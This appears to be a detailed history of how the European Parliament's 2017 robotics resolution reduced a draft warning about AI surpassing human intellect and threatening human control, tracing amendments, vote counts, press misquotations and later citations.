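# The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution and the warning that AI could surpass human intellect

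## What the Parliament adopted in 2017 and what it did not

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and artificial intelligence. Its members wanted the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who pays when a robot causes damage. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017), also says that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". That clause is all that remains of a longer warning in a draft report of the same title, which Mady Delvaux wrote for the Parliament's legal affairs committee (Delvaux, 2016). The draft, dated 31 May, warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and then threaten humanity's control over its own creation, and even its survival. The committee cut most of this warning before the full Parliament voted, but writers on AI often cite the resolution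 as the source of the full warning.

### The two sentences

The draft and the resolution share a title, which makes them easy to confuse. In both, the sentence on AI is a recital, one of the lettered "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for a resolution. Delvaux's draft warning was recital I, and the version the Parliament adopted is recital P.

| Element | Draft warning (recital I, 31 May 2016) | Adopted recital (recital P, 16 February 2017) |
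|---|---|---|
| Time | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Surpassing human intellect | "AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" | the same words |
| Preparation | "if not prepared for" | absent |
| Control | "a challenge to humanity's capacity to control its own creation" | absent |
| Destiny | "perhaps also to its capacity to be in charge of its own destiny" | absent |
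| Survival | "to ensure the survival of the species" | absent |

Delvaux warned in her recital that AI might surpass human intellect and that, if nobody had prepared for this, people might lose control of it, meaning they could no longer direct, correct or stop it. They might then, "perhaps", lose charge of their own future and fail to secure the survival of the species. She hedged each step and opened the recital with the words "ultimately there is a possibility", which the Parliament kept.

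The adopted recital keeps only the first link, which without the others no longer describes a danger and could as easily be read as a hope. The new date also matters, because anyone can check a 2016 forecast of "a few decades" by about the middle of the century, whereas "in the long-term" sets no date by which the forecast would turn out to be wrong. The resolution also omits the draft's most distant hope, Delvaux's mention of a potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term.

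### How the text came about

In most fields, only the Commission may propose a European law. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal by a majority of all its members, not just of those present. The robotics resolution is such a request.

Such a request starts in a committee, here the committee on legal affairs (JURI). The committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and steers it to a vote, in this case Delvaux. The draft report gives the rapporteur's opening position, before any vote has taken place. Other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file and negotiate over it. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files, lists five shadow rapporteurs for the robotics file, six other committees that gave opinions, and 926 amendments. After the committee votes,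 its report goes to the plenary, the sitting of all members, who may change it again. Only the text that the plenary adopts is the Parliament's own.

The file has the number 2015/2103(INL), and its main stages were these:

| Date | Stage | Document | The sentence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | Draft report | PE582.443v01-00 | recital I, long form |
| 26 October 2016 | Amendments in the legal affairs committee | PE592.395 and PE592.405 | open to amendment |
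| 12 January 2017 | Committee vote: 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions | | short form |
| 27 January 2017 | Committee report | A8-0005/2017 | recital Q, short form |
| 16 February 2017 | Adoption in plenary | P8_TA(2017)0051 | recital P, short form |

Parltrack gives the date of the amendments, and European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* gives the date of the committee vote. MacSurfer's news item *Robot kill switches & legal status* gives the committee's vote count.

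The warning that AI could surpass human intellect had its final wording before it reached the plenary. Recital Q of the committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), matches the adopted recital word for word. Only the letter changed, because the plenary deleted recital K, which included a suggestion that governments examine a tax on the work of robots. Recitals L to W each moved up one letter, so Q became P.

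### What legal force it had

The resolution opens with recitals. Numbered paragraphs follow, most of which begin with a verb such as "Calls on", "Asks" or "Considers", and in these the Parliament set out what it wanted. An annex adds detail. The sentence warning that AI could surpass human intellect is in a recital, so the Parliament noted the possibility without asking anyone to act on it.

Two of the resolution's numbered paragraphs come close to the subject of the draft warning. In paragraph 3 the European Parliament considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". In paragraph 7 it called on the Commission and the member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI. Both passages are already in the committee's report, but neither appears in the corresponding chapters of the draft,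 where Delvaux had asked instead for research programmes with a mechanism for "short-term verification of the outcomes". The committee's text thus left out the warning that gave a reason to worry about control, but added a demand for human control.

The numbered paragraphs were not binding either. The Commission need not follow the Parliament's recommendations but must give its reasons if it refuses, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, a news report on the vote. Even if the Commission had agreed to everything, its proposal would have needed approval from the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, to become law. The Commission replied in document SP(2017)310. One objection to the request, in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, was that the Union already had laws that applied to robots, including the Machinery Directive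 and the General Product Safety Directive.

### What the resolution was about

The resolution is mainly about liability, which takes up ten recitals and eleven numbered paragraphs, compared with a single recital on AI and human intellect. The European Parliament saw a gap in the existing rules, which let a victim claim compensation if the harm can be traced to a particular person (a manufacturer, operator, owner or user) who could have foreseen and avoided it. The Union's 1985 product liability directive covers robots that left the factory with a defect, but the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience might do harm that no person foresaw and no manufacturing defect explains, and then the victim may have nobody to sue.

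The Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", a much shorter period than the "few decades" in the draft's warning that AI could surpass human intellect. The requested legislation was meant to address nearer problems, with driverless cars a high priority.

Parliament left the Commission to decide between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under what the resolution calls a risk management approach, the person who was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects is liable, negligent or not. Paragraph 59 then lists arrangements for the Commission to study. Owners or producers could be required to take out insurance, as car owners are. A fund could compensate for damage that no insurance covers,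 with limited liability for those who pay into it. A public register could show which fund covers which robot.

The last item on that list, point (f), became notorious. In it, the Parliament asked the Commission only to explore the implications of creating, "in the long run", a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This status would be a legal device for paying compensation, similar in purpose to the other items in the paragraph. In paragraph 56, members had noted that, at least at the present stage, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

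In the rest of the resolution, the Parliament asked for common definitions of smart robots and an EU-wide register of advanced ones. It also asked the Commission to consider designating a European agency for robotics and AI to supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. The annexed charter contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The resolution also has chapters on drones, care of the elderly, surgical robots, prostheses, education and employment.

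The plenary fight was over employment. The day before the vote, Delvaux pleaded for a rational debate on a universal income, according to the European Parliament's (2017) report of the sitting. The plenary refused, and it also rejected the robot tax. The tax's rejection relieved the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which told Insurance Journal (2017) that such a tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment. In a statement quoted by EU Reporter, Delvaux blamed a "right-wing coalition" for ignoring possible harm to the job market, but did not complain about the sentence on AI.

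### The final vote

Published accounts disagree about the vote on the resolution. EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the Legislative Observatory, the Parliament's own database of procedures, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Those figures are an error, which also appears in Parltrack's copy of the summary.

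The Observatory's summary gives the wrong figure for the vote on the resolution. *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the European Parliament's official minutes, records the vote on the resolution as a whole as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, and a list of names confirms it. Two rows higher in the same table is a vote of 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, on the second part of recital AD. The liberal group, ALDE, had asked for a separate vote on a phrase that corresponds to the English word "strictly" in a clause about who "could be held strictly liable" for a robot's acts, and members voted to keep it. The Observatory's figure was most likely copied from that row by mistake.

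*Delvaux report adopted the European Parliament enters into transhumanist fiction*, an item on the bioethics news site Gènéthique, gives a third total for the adoption vote, 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions. Those numbers come from the vote on electronic persons. According to the minutes, 285 members voted to delete point (f) of paragraph 59 and 313 voted against deleting it.

The outcome also looks closer with the correct figure than with the Observatory's. Article 225 requires a majority of all members, and the Parliament then had 751 seats, so the resolution needed 376 votes. It passed with 20 to spare, and abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The robot tax recital had lost by only 14 votes, 302 to 288, with 22 abstentions. The passage on a basic income lost by a wider margin, 328 to 286, with 8 abstentions.

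At ALDE's request, Parliament voted separately on the sentence about AI, which was then recital Q. Members could have removed it without changing the rest of the text, but they voted to keep it. The minutes record the result only as a plus sign, with no count or names, so they don't show how many members wanted to remove the sentence or why ALDE singled it out. ALDE's members voted 43 to 10 against the resolution as a whole, with six abstaining.

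## How the committee cut the warning down

### Where the sentence came from

On 20 January 2015, more than a year before Delvaux finished her draft, the legal affairs committee decided to set up a working group on robotics and AI. Delvaux chaired the group, which also had members from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. According to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, its purpose was to prepare for civil law rules, partly by exchanging views with academic experts.

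One of those experts was Andrea Bertolini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, whose subject was liability. The committee first heard him in September 2014. That hearing led to the creation of the working group, according to *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), a notice from his own school and so not an impartial source. He was due to speak again, on liability models and risk management, at a public hearing in 2016. The committee held that hearing on 21 April with legal and engineering experts, according to Post & Parcel's *European Parliament legal committee focuses on "rise of the robots"*. Delvaux was already writing the draft by then, according to EU Reporter.

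None of these accounts identifies anyone who told the committee that AI might threaten the survival of the species. *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) has footnotes for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and for the Schuman Declaration of 1950, but none for the forecast that AI could surpass human intellect within "a few decades". In the explanatory statement to the committee's final report, Delvaux wrote that the working group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds", without naming them. She didn't mention superhuman AI there, but the committee had already cut the warning, so the omission proves little. In the plenary she especially thanked the team from STOA, the Parliament's own service for assessing science and technology. STOA is therefore a possible source of the warning, though there is no direct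 evidence for it.

Delvaux did not oppose robots. In an April article, she discussed the economists' argument that every technological revolution has created more jobs than it destroyed (Delvaux, 2016). In October she told an interviewer that robots would benefit the economy and might bring industry back to Europe, according to Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016).

The committee planned to discuss the danger itself at a workshop on 17 October 2016, to which it invited members of national parliaments. The draft programme, the European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists a first session called "Will artificial intelligence bring in utopia or destruction?" The session was to open with a keynote on AI as a threat to human development, though the organisers had not yet confirmed a speaker. The computer scientists Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova,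 and Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, were to follow. Both had signed the January 2015 open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, according to the Danish parliament's copy of the invitation, Folketinget's *Invitation til en workshop med Europa-Parlamentets Retsudvalg (JURI) om robotter* (2016). The workshop came too late to be the source of the draft warning, but it took place nine days before the date on the committee's amendments. Whether it influenced any of them is unknown.

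### Five amendments to one recital

Delvaux's draft set out the dangers in a series of recitals. The recitals began with lost jobs, went on to faulty or hacked robots, personal data and human dignity, and ended with the warning that AI could surpass human intellect. Seven members proposed changes to that last recital in five amendments, which appear in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the first volume of the committee's amendments.

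| Amendment | Proposed by | Time | Control and survival | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas, Matthijs van Miltenburg | cut | cut | whole recital deleted |
| 61 | Axel Voss | "a few decades" | cut | none |
| 62 | Angel Dzhambazki | "a few decades" | kept | "if not closely monitored" replaces "if not prepared for"; "at some future point" added |
| 63 | Notis Marias | "a few decades" | kept | AI surpasses human intellect "to some degree" |
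| 64 | Mady Delvaux | "in a long-term perspective" | kept | none |
| Adopted recital | | "in the long-term" | cut | "in a manner" cut |

Three of the five amendments would have kept the warning of a danger to human control and survival. Only Delvaux wanted to replace "a few decades", which she had written herself, with a vaguer date. The members gave no printed reasons for any of the five, so their motives can only be inferred from their other proposals and what they said in the plenary.

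Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg, of the liberal ALDE group, also wanted to delete the draft's opening recital, on Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. They proposed replacing the next recital, in which humankind "stands on the threshold of an era", with a sentence about falling production costs and the need to assess what AI means for fundamental rights. Another of their amendments listed what they saw as the problems of machine learning: discrimination, due process, transparency and decisions that people cannot understand. Kallas, who later became prime minister of Estonia, told the plenary that books and films were good for starting emotional discussions but a poor basis for decisions, and that anyone who thinks of robots "in terms of Star Wars and Terminator" misunderstands them.

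The apparent case for deletion is that a legislature should use its authority to address harms it can describe and regulate, and that a sentence about the end of the species would distract from them. This case is reasonable but inferred, because Kallas spoke after the committee had cut the warning, and she was objecting to strict liability and electronic persons. The three members did not all object to thinking far ahead, since Schaake and van Miltenburg proposed a European debate on a universal basic income.

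Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept both the possibility of superhuman AI and the forecast date but cut the consequences, so his sentence in the English version breaks off at "in a manner". In the recital on human dignity, he likewise replaced Delvaux's statement that effects on dignity "may be difficult to estimate" with a requirement that dignity be guaranteed at all times when robots and people interact. He may have preferred a legal rule to a description of what might go wrong. In the plenary he warned that algorithms were increasingly replacing human skills and that the legal system was unprepared, but he did not discuss superhuman AI.

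Dzhambazki and Marias both sat with the conservative ECR group. Dzhambazki's version would have made safety depend on continuous monitoring rather than on preparation. He also wanted the Frankenstein recital to mention that people had feared intelligent machines as well as fantasised about them. Although he took the danger seriously, he opposed the law that Delvaux was asking for, telling the plenary that it would be premature and that the subject needed more study.

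Marias was the most openly alarmed of the seven. He proposed a new recital that named "the alienation of human nature itself" as the main concern and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking as an objector to the development of AI. The committee did not adopt it. Given his alarm, his phrase "to some degree" is surprising because it weakens the claim that AI will surpass people, though perhaps he only meant to make the claim easier to defend.

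Delvaux's own change is the hardest to explain, because she gave up the date but defended everything else. Two of her other amendments help explain it. In amendment 19 she deleted the promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" but kept the warning. In amendment 303, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, she kept the request for a law covering the next 10 to 15 years, and asked the Commission to update that law once it became possible to build robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict at present. She seems to have wanted to separate what the law could address now from what it would have to address later, and a forecast of "a few decades" did not fit clearly into either category.

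Her remarks to the plenary about jobs suggest an argument for keeping the rest of the warning. She said nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created, so politicians should prepare for different scenarios. She would not have "the arrogance" to tell worried people that their fears were unjustified. The draft warning also presents an uncertain outcome and a reason to prepare for it, but she did not make the connection herself.

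### How the pieces came together

The adopted recital matches none of the five amendments. It includes the cut Voss proposed and, almost word for word, the time horizon Delvaux proposed. The committee must therefore have combined the two, most likely in a compromise amendment, which is how a rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs usually settle rival proposals. No copy of such a compromise has surfaced, so it is not known who suggested the combination or whether Delvaux resisted it.

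The committee used the same method elsewhere in the text. Recital B of the draft called on the legislature to consider all the implications of the new industrial revolution. Jean-Marie Cavada, the liberals' shadow rapporteur, wanted this to read "its legal and ethical implications". Daniel Buda wanted to add "and effects", and Dzhambazki wanted a warning against halting innovation. The committee included all three changes but softened Dzhambazki's to "without stifling innovation". Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member who had tabled amendments of his own, told the plenary that the report was obviously a product of compromises.

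Some members wanted no sentence on superhuman AI, while others wanted the full warning with small changes. The obvious compromise on recital I was to mention only the possibility, which gave each side something. This also removed the words "if not prepared for", the only part of the recital that implied a task for lawmakers.

The committee cut other speculation too. Delvaux's draft applied Asimov's laws to the designers of robots "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". Therese Comodini Cachia, shadow rapporteur for the Christian Democrats, and her colleague Michał Boni proposed dropping the clause on self-awareness, and the committee dropped it. If the committee aimed to clear science fiction out of the text, it was inconsistent, because it kept the references to Frankenstein and the Golem even though four members had asked to remove them.

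### What members said in the plenary

The plenary debated the report on 15 February 2017. The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), the Polish edition of the verbatim record, shows that most speakers talked about jobs, liability and electronic persons. Nobody asked to restore the wording the committee had cut. Delvaux, Voss, Dzhambazki and Marias all spoke without raising the possibility that AI might surpass human intellect.

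Two others did. Laura Ferrara, an Italian member who had been a shadow rapporteur, said that this possibility required ethical reflection the Parliament could not avoid. Her examples, though, were bionic implants, military drones and a driverless car that must choose between its passenger and a group of bystanders. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, went further than Delvaux's draft. He said that the intelligence of robots would exceed human capacities "in the near future", and he praised the report for addressing this. As a remedy, he wanted ethical principles such as respect for privacy and human freedom. He then argued against electronic persons, saying that no artificial intelligence could compare with the spiritual side of a human being.

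Karima Delli, a French Green, came closest to discussing loss of control. She asked how people could be sure that a human could take back control at the slightest problem. She was talking about driverless cars and drones, but she ended by calling for the precautionary principle to be put at the centre of the work, for the sake of "the whole of humanity". That principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established whether it is real.

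Lidia Senra Rodríguez, a Spanish member of the left-wing group, was the only one to discuss the recital itself, in a written statement. She did not dispute that AI might surpass human intellect. She argued that because people make AI, it would serve the ruling classes, and that the Parliament should first set limits on how far society wants to use it. She feared that a few people would use the technology to dominate the rest, which is a different danger from machines that nobody can control.

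Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, objected to "the fears raised in the report" and asked legislators to "keep our vision closer to the ground". Carlos Moedas, the EU commissioner for research, spoke of creative and social activities "where robots cannot and will never replace us". If he meant this literally, he was denying that AI could surpass human intellect, a possibility the Parliament recorded the next day.

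Parltrack lists recorded votes on nine other recitals, but none on this one. Three ALDE members had tried to delete it in committee, and the group's request for a separate vote on it suggests that some liberals still wanted it removed.

### Two readings of the cut

There is good evidence that the committee declined to warn. Its members had a full warning in front of them, along with three amendments that would have kept it almost whole, and they chose to remove the danger. The plenary never faced that choice, because the text it received had only the short sentence saying that AI could surpass human intellect. The members who voted on 16 February could keep or delete that sentence, and they kept it. The adopted recital leaves out the danger but does not deny it, since nothing in it implies that people would stay in control of an AI that surpassed them.

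On the other reading, the Parliament did give the warning in substance, but elsewhere in the resolution. *Regulating robots* (2019), a light-hearted commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, interprets paragraph 3's demand for human control as a precaution "lest our robotic friends become too clever or powerful". Paragraph 3 can be read that way, since control "at all times" would include a time when AI surpassed human intellect.

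The rest of paragraph 3 makes this reading less likely. The sentence begins with the principle that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them, which the committee copied word for word from the industry committee's opinion. Kallas, the rapporteur for that opinion, had wanted to delete the draft warning. The sentence ends with the emotional attachment that children, elderly people and people with disabilities may form to robots. Because "control" appears between a point about work and a point about care, it most naturally means that a person stays in charge of a particular machine. The annexed code and licences fit this narrower sense, since under them designers should build in "kill switches" and let users undo a robot's actions.

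The civil liberties committee's opinion, adopted in November 2016 by 47 votes to none with two abstentions, better supports the second reading. Its members wanted firm principles for AI capable of "self-learning or even evolving to self-modify", including that a robot must obey a human being and remain under human control. A system that rewrites itself is much closer to what Delvaux had warned about than a care robot is. The opinion may be the source of the demand for control in paragraph 3, but that paragraph doesn't mention machines that modify themselves.

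In paragraph 7, the Parliament asked for research on long-term risks but named none of them, and it paired the request with a call for public dialogue on the consequences of the technology. The industry committee had also asked for a "long-term assessment", in a passage that began with the automation of jobs. The precautionary principle appears in a separate request in paragraph 7, about bringing products from the laboratory to the market after safety evaluations, and does not govern the research on long-term risks.

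The committee's recital G expresses worry about the distant future more directly. It began as an amendment by Dzhambazki, who wrote that in the long term the trend towards machines able "to think and make decisions independently" raised a variety of concerns about society as a whole. The committee accepted nearly all of it but replaced "to think" with "to be trained". As a result, the general concern about autonomous machines is in recital G and the possibility of superhuman AI is ten recitals later, in recital Q, and nothing in either recital connects the two.

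## How the deleted sentence came to be quoted as the Parliament's

### The first reports, June 2016

The first journalists to cover Delvaux's draft described its status correctly. In a story of 21 June 2016, which Fortune published as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), Reuters called it a draft motion dated 31 May. A day later CNN (2016) quoted the draft's warning. It called the text a draft throughout, named Delvaux as the author and explained that the full Parliament might vote on it later that year.

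CNN shortened the quotation, writing that AI could challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation and ... the survival of the species". The ellipsis removed the phrase about humanity's destiny, along with the words "consequently" and "perhaps". As a result, the danger to survival, which Delvaux had presented as a possible result of losing control, appeared as a separate danger of equal weight. The quotation also began after her opening hedge, "ultimately there is a possibility".

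### After the committee vote

The legal affairs committee approved its version, without the draft's warning about superhuman AI, on 12 January 2017, but its report is dated 27 January. In between, reporters had a press statement from the Parliament and the draft from the previous May. *New rules for robots backed by European Parliament committee*, a news item the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote after the committee vote, noted that the approved resolution was "not yet publicly available" and inferred from the press statement that its contents would be "broadly similar" to the draft. This was a fair guess for insurance, the compensation fund and electronic persons, but wrong for the warning. Pinsent Masons did not quote the warning, however, and labelled everything it took from the draft.

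The BBC's *MEPs vote on robots' legal status* was less careful. It opens by reporting that members had called for rules on robots, then describes "the report" and quotes most of the draft warning without mentioning that the wording came from a draft. It also mentions "virtually unbounded prosperity" and applies Asimov's laws to robots that become self-aware. Neither passage is in the resolution, which shows that the BBC was using the draft. The BBC did make clear that a further vote lay ahead, so its mistake was to treat the rapporteur's opening position as the text that the committee had approved.

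The BBC's page shows no date, but the BBC had probably published its story by the evening of 12 January, when JOE (2017), a British entertainment site, repeated what a lawyer had told the BBC.

Euronews and the news agency AFP did not print the sentence. Euronews' *MEPs demand EU-wide rules on robots and AI* correctly refers to a draft report and presents the forecast as a question about whether AI could overtake human intelligence within the next few decades. But the article describes an outdated draft, quoting a call for the legislature to consider "all its implications" that the committee had already changed.

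AFP's story, *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), quotes Delvaux as telling the news site EurActiv that without rules humanity could face an "apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters". If EurActiv quoted her accurately, she described the danger more vividly in an interview than in her draft. But the remark is separate from the deleted sentence and does not mention AI surpassing human intellect. AFP also began by reporting that members of the European Parliament had "passed a resolution", and only later explained that only a committee had voted.

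Future Timeline's *EU considers “electronic personhood” for robots* (2017), a 24 January post on a site about predictions, reproduces nearly all of the draft warning and attributes it to "the Committee's report". Twelve days earlier, the committee had voted for a text that left most of the warning out. The post also begins with the statement that the European Parliament had proposed a new legal framework, so a reader could easily take the warning for the Parliament's.

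The delay in publishing the approved text is the most likely cause of these mistakes. Journalists could not have learned what the committee had accepted from the October amendments, which showed only what members had proposed. They could check the committee's report from 27 January, but the BBC's page has no note about the change. The draft also circulates under misleading labels. A copy of Delvaux's text on a server of Queen Mary University of London is titled "Report European Parliament, Electronic personhood 2017", although its first page is dated 31 May 2016 and marked "draft report".

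In a 2017 opinion piece for Robohub, *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, a roboticist complained that most reports of the committee's vote had led with "personhood" for robots and neglected its proposals on ethics. This focus may help explain why so few people checked the wording of a recital on superhuman AI.

### Misreadings

Some writers also changed the sentence's meaning. The security company Sophos correctly identified its source as the original motion, published the previous May, but wrote that a robot might gain the "capacity to be in charge of its own destiny". In Delvaux's sentence that capacity belongs to humanity, and AI might threaten it. Sophos had split the quotation after "creation" and left out the words "perhaps also to", which show that the second capacity, like the first, is something people could lose. Sophos then used its misreading to support the claim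 that the future of the human race was at stake.

The Irish radio station 98FM shortened the forecast in *MEPs Discuss Need For 'Kill Switch' In Robots And AI*, reporting that machines could surpass human intellectual capacity "in a matter of years", where Delvaux had written "a few decades". The station also stated as fact that robots "pose a challenge to humanity's capacity... and the survival of the species", where Delvaux had written "could pose". It gave this challenge as the reason for the proposed European agency, which Delvaux had not connected with the survival of the species.

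JOE made the forecast more confident in another way, by referring to AI that "could easily outstrip the capabilities of human inventors". Delvaux had called this possible, not easy. JOE and 98FM both seem to have taken their accounts of the draft from the BBC's story, since JOE credits the BBC for its lawyer's comments and 98FM repeats several of the BBC's details almost word for word.

Others treated the sentence as Delvaux's personal warning. Anderson (2017), in *EU Parliament Committee Votes to Give Robots Rights*, introduced the complete quotation with "she issued a stern warning". This is more accurate than attributing it to the committee, because Delvaux did write it. But by January 2017 she had dropped "a few decades", so "stern" fits only the part about control and survival. Anderson was less accurate about the vote, presenting a request to study electronic personhood for robots as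 a decision to grant it.

The International Business Times linked the vote to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that far exceed human intelligence. The article suggested that European lawmakers were following Bostrom's advice to make rules for controlling such machines before an "intelligence explosion". No evidence supports this. Delvaux did not cite Bostrom in her draft, and by the day of the vote the committee had removed the passage that most resembled his argument.

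### Later citations

Clear examples of either sentence in later work are scarce. Both may appear more widely in lists of quotations or on campaign pages about AI risk, but the scarcity does not support the idea that scholars regularly cite the Parliament for the draft warning.

One scholarly paper, *Policy Scan and Technology Strategy Design methodology* (2018), does quote the adopted recital, with the correct phrase "in the long-term", but misdates the resolution to February 2016. It then continues the sentence with words that are not in the recital, describing an event that might have a "disruptive effect on the foundations of socio-economic organization of human society". This is a different danger from the one the committee had removed, and a reader could easily take the added words for the Parliament's own.

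The draft also remained in use after the Parliament had replaced it. More than a year after the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) referred to a report "dated 31 May 2016" on which the Parliament "is already working". It cited the draft on liability and compulsory insurance, but not for the warning.

Scholars have continued to discuss electronic persons for longer. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* quotes the Parliament's text on them, and so does *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which also discusses a 2018 open letter opposing the proposal. The letter's signatories thought it "highly counter-intuitive" to call machines persons when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. The two papers give the number of signatories as 156 and 285, probably because people kept signing. The dispute was about paragraph 59(f), not the recital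 on superhuman AI.

The adopted wording reappeared in the Parliament in 2020, when the culture committee was preparing an opinion on intellectual property and AI. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2020/2015(INI)* (2020) lists an amendment by Bellamy, a French member, that includes the statement that "in the long-term, AI may surpass human intellectual capacity". The same clause is in an amendment listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2015(INI)*, so Bellamy probably did not write it. Both members must have been amending a draft opinion that already contained it. Sabine Verheyen was responsible for that opinion. Bellamy's own addition seems to have been a clause on marketing authorisation for products made with AI.

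Verheyen's paragraph appears to combine three recitals from the 2017 resolution. In recital V, the European Parliament wrote that the technology should serve humanity and that its benefits should be broadly shared. The sentence on human intellect came from recital P. The demand for "human control and verification" resembles recital Q, which concerns automated decisions by businesses and public authorities. Verheyen's draft joined the last two with the word "therefore", which made the prospect of superhuman AI a reason for safeguards, a connection that does not appear in the 2017 resolution.

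Members again disagreed about the sentence. Dace Melbārde wanted it to say that AI may "in some areas even surpass" people, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Dace MELBĀRDE related to 2020/2015(INI)*. Ibán García del Blanco seems to have proposed replacing it with a description of AI as a fast-changing collection of technologies, judging by Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2015(INI)*. None of these four amendments restored the references to the loss of control or the survival of the species.

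### Was the Parliament first?

On the day of the final vote, the Christian Democrats' group announced in a press release, EPP Group's *AI* (2017), that the European Parliament was "the first parliament to debate robotics and artificial intelligence", but gave no evidence for this. The group also called its own member Therese Comodini Cachia the Parliament's rapporteur, although she was a shadow rapporteur.

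The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the subject in March 2016 and took oral evidence on 24 May, a week before the date on Delvaux's draft. The committee's record of that session, *Oral evidence* (2016), lists a joint written submission from four organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

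The committee published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), on 12 October, four months before the European Parliament's resolution. Its members wrote that nobody had yet developed general AI comparable to human intelligence, and that experts disagreed about whether this was possible and when it might happen. They then quoted Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, who had argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee did not endorse or reject this warning.

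The British members also discussed control in more technical detail than the Europeans did. They described work by Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford on code that would let people repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. This work addresses how to keep control of a machine that learns, whereas the kill switches in the European resolution are a general design requirement.

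The British committee left superhuman AI out of its conclusions, however. The issues it listed there were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field and recommended a standing commission on AI. Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. The committee cited Delvaux's draft, correctly labelled as a draft, as an example of European work on ethics, but did not mention its warning.

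Whether the European Parliament was first therefore depends on what counts as being first. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group in January 2015, more than a year before the British inquiry began. The British committee published an agreed report first, and the passage quoting Hawking is closer to a warning than anything in recital P. But only a committee had agreed that report, whereas the European Parliament voted on its resolution in plenary. The resolution may have been the first adopted by a whole parliament to mention superhuman AI, though the EPP Group's release does not establish even that.

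The claim that this was the first parliamentary warning about human survival is weaker, because it relies on the date of the draft and the authority of the resolution, and no single document has both. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a separate body from the EU, also adopted a text on AI and human rights in 2017. As summarised in *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), that text concerned personal data, private life and human responsibility for AI systems.

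### How to cite each version

Because the titles are so similar, a citation needs the document number and the date. The draft warning should be attributed to Delvaux and labelled "draft", and only the short sentence should be attributed to the Parliament.

| Version | Citation |
|---|---|
| Draft warning | Mady Delvaux, *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, PE582.443v01-00, 31 May 2016, recital I |
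| Committee's short version | Committee on Legal Affairs, rapporteur Mady Delvaux, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, A8-0005/2017, 27 January 2017, recital Q |
| Adopted recital | European Parliament, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, resolution of 16 February 2017, P8_TA(2017)0051, recital P |

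## Whether the warning was justified

### The critics' case

The legal affairs committee commissioned a study of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois in France. She finished it in October 2016, the month members proposed their amendments. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) criticised much of the draft and traced some of its ideas, though not the warning, to science fiction.

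She mainly objected to the idea of an electronic person, which also drew most of the public's attention. She argued that a company can be a legal person only because humans act for it. A robot would therefore either need a human to act for it, which would make the status pointless, or have to act in law on its own, which she thought would probably remain impossible for a long time.

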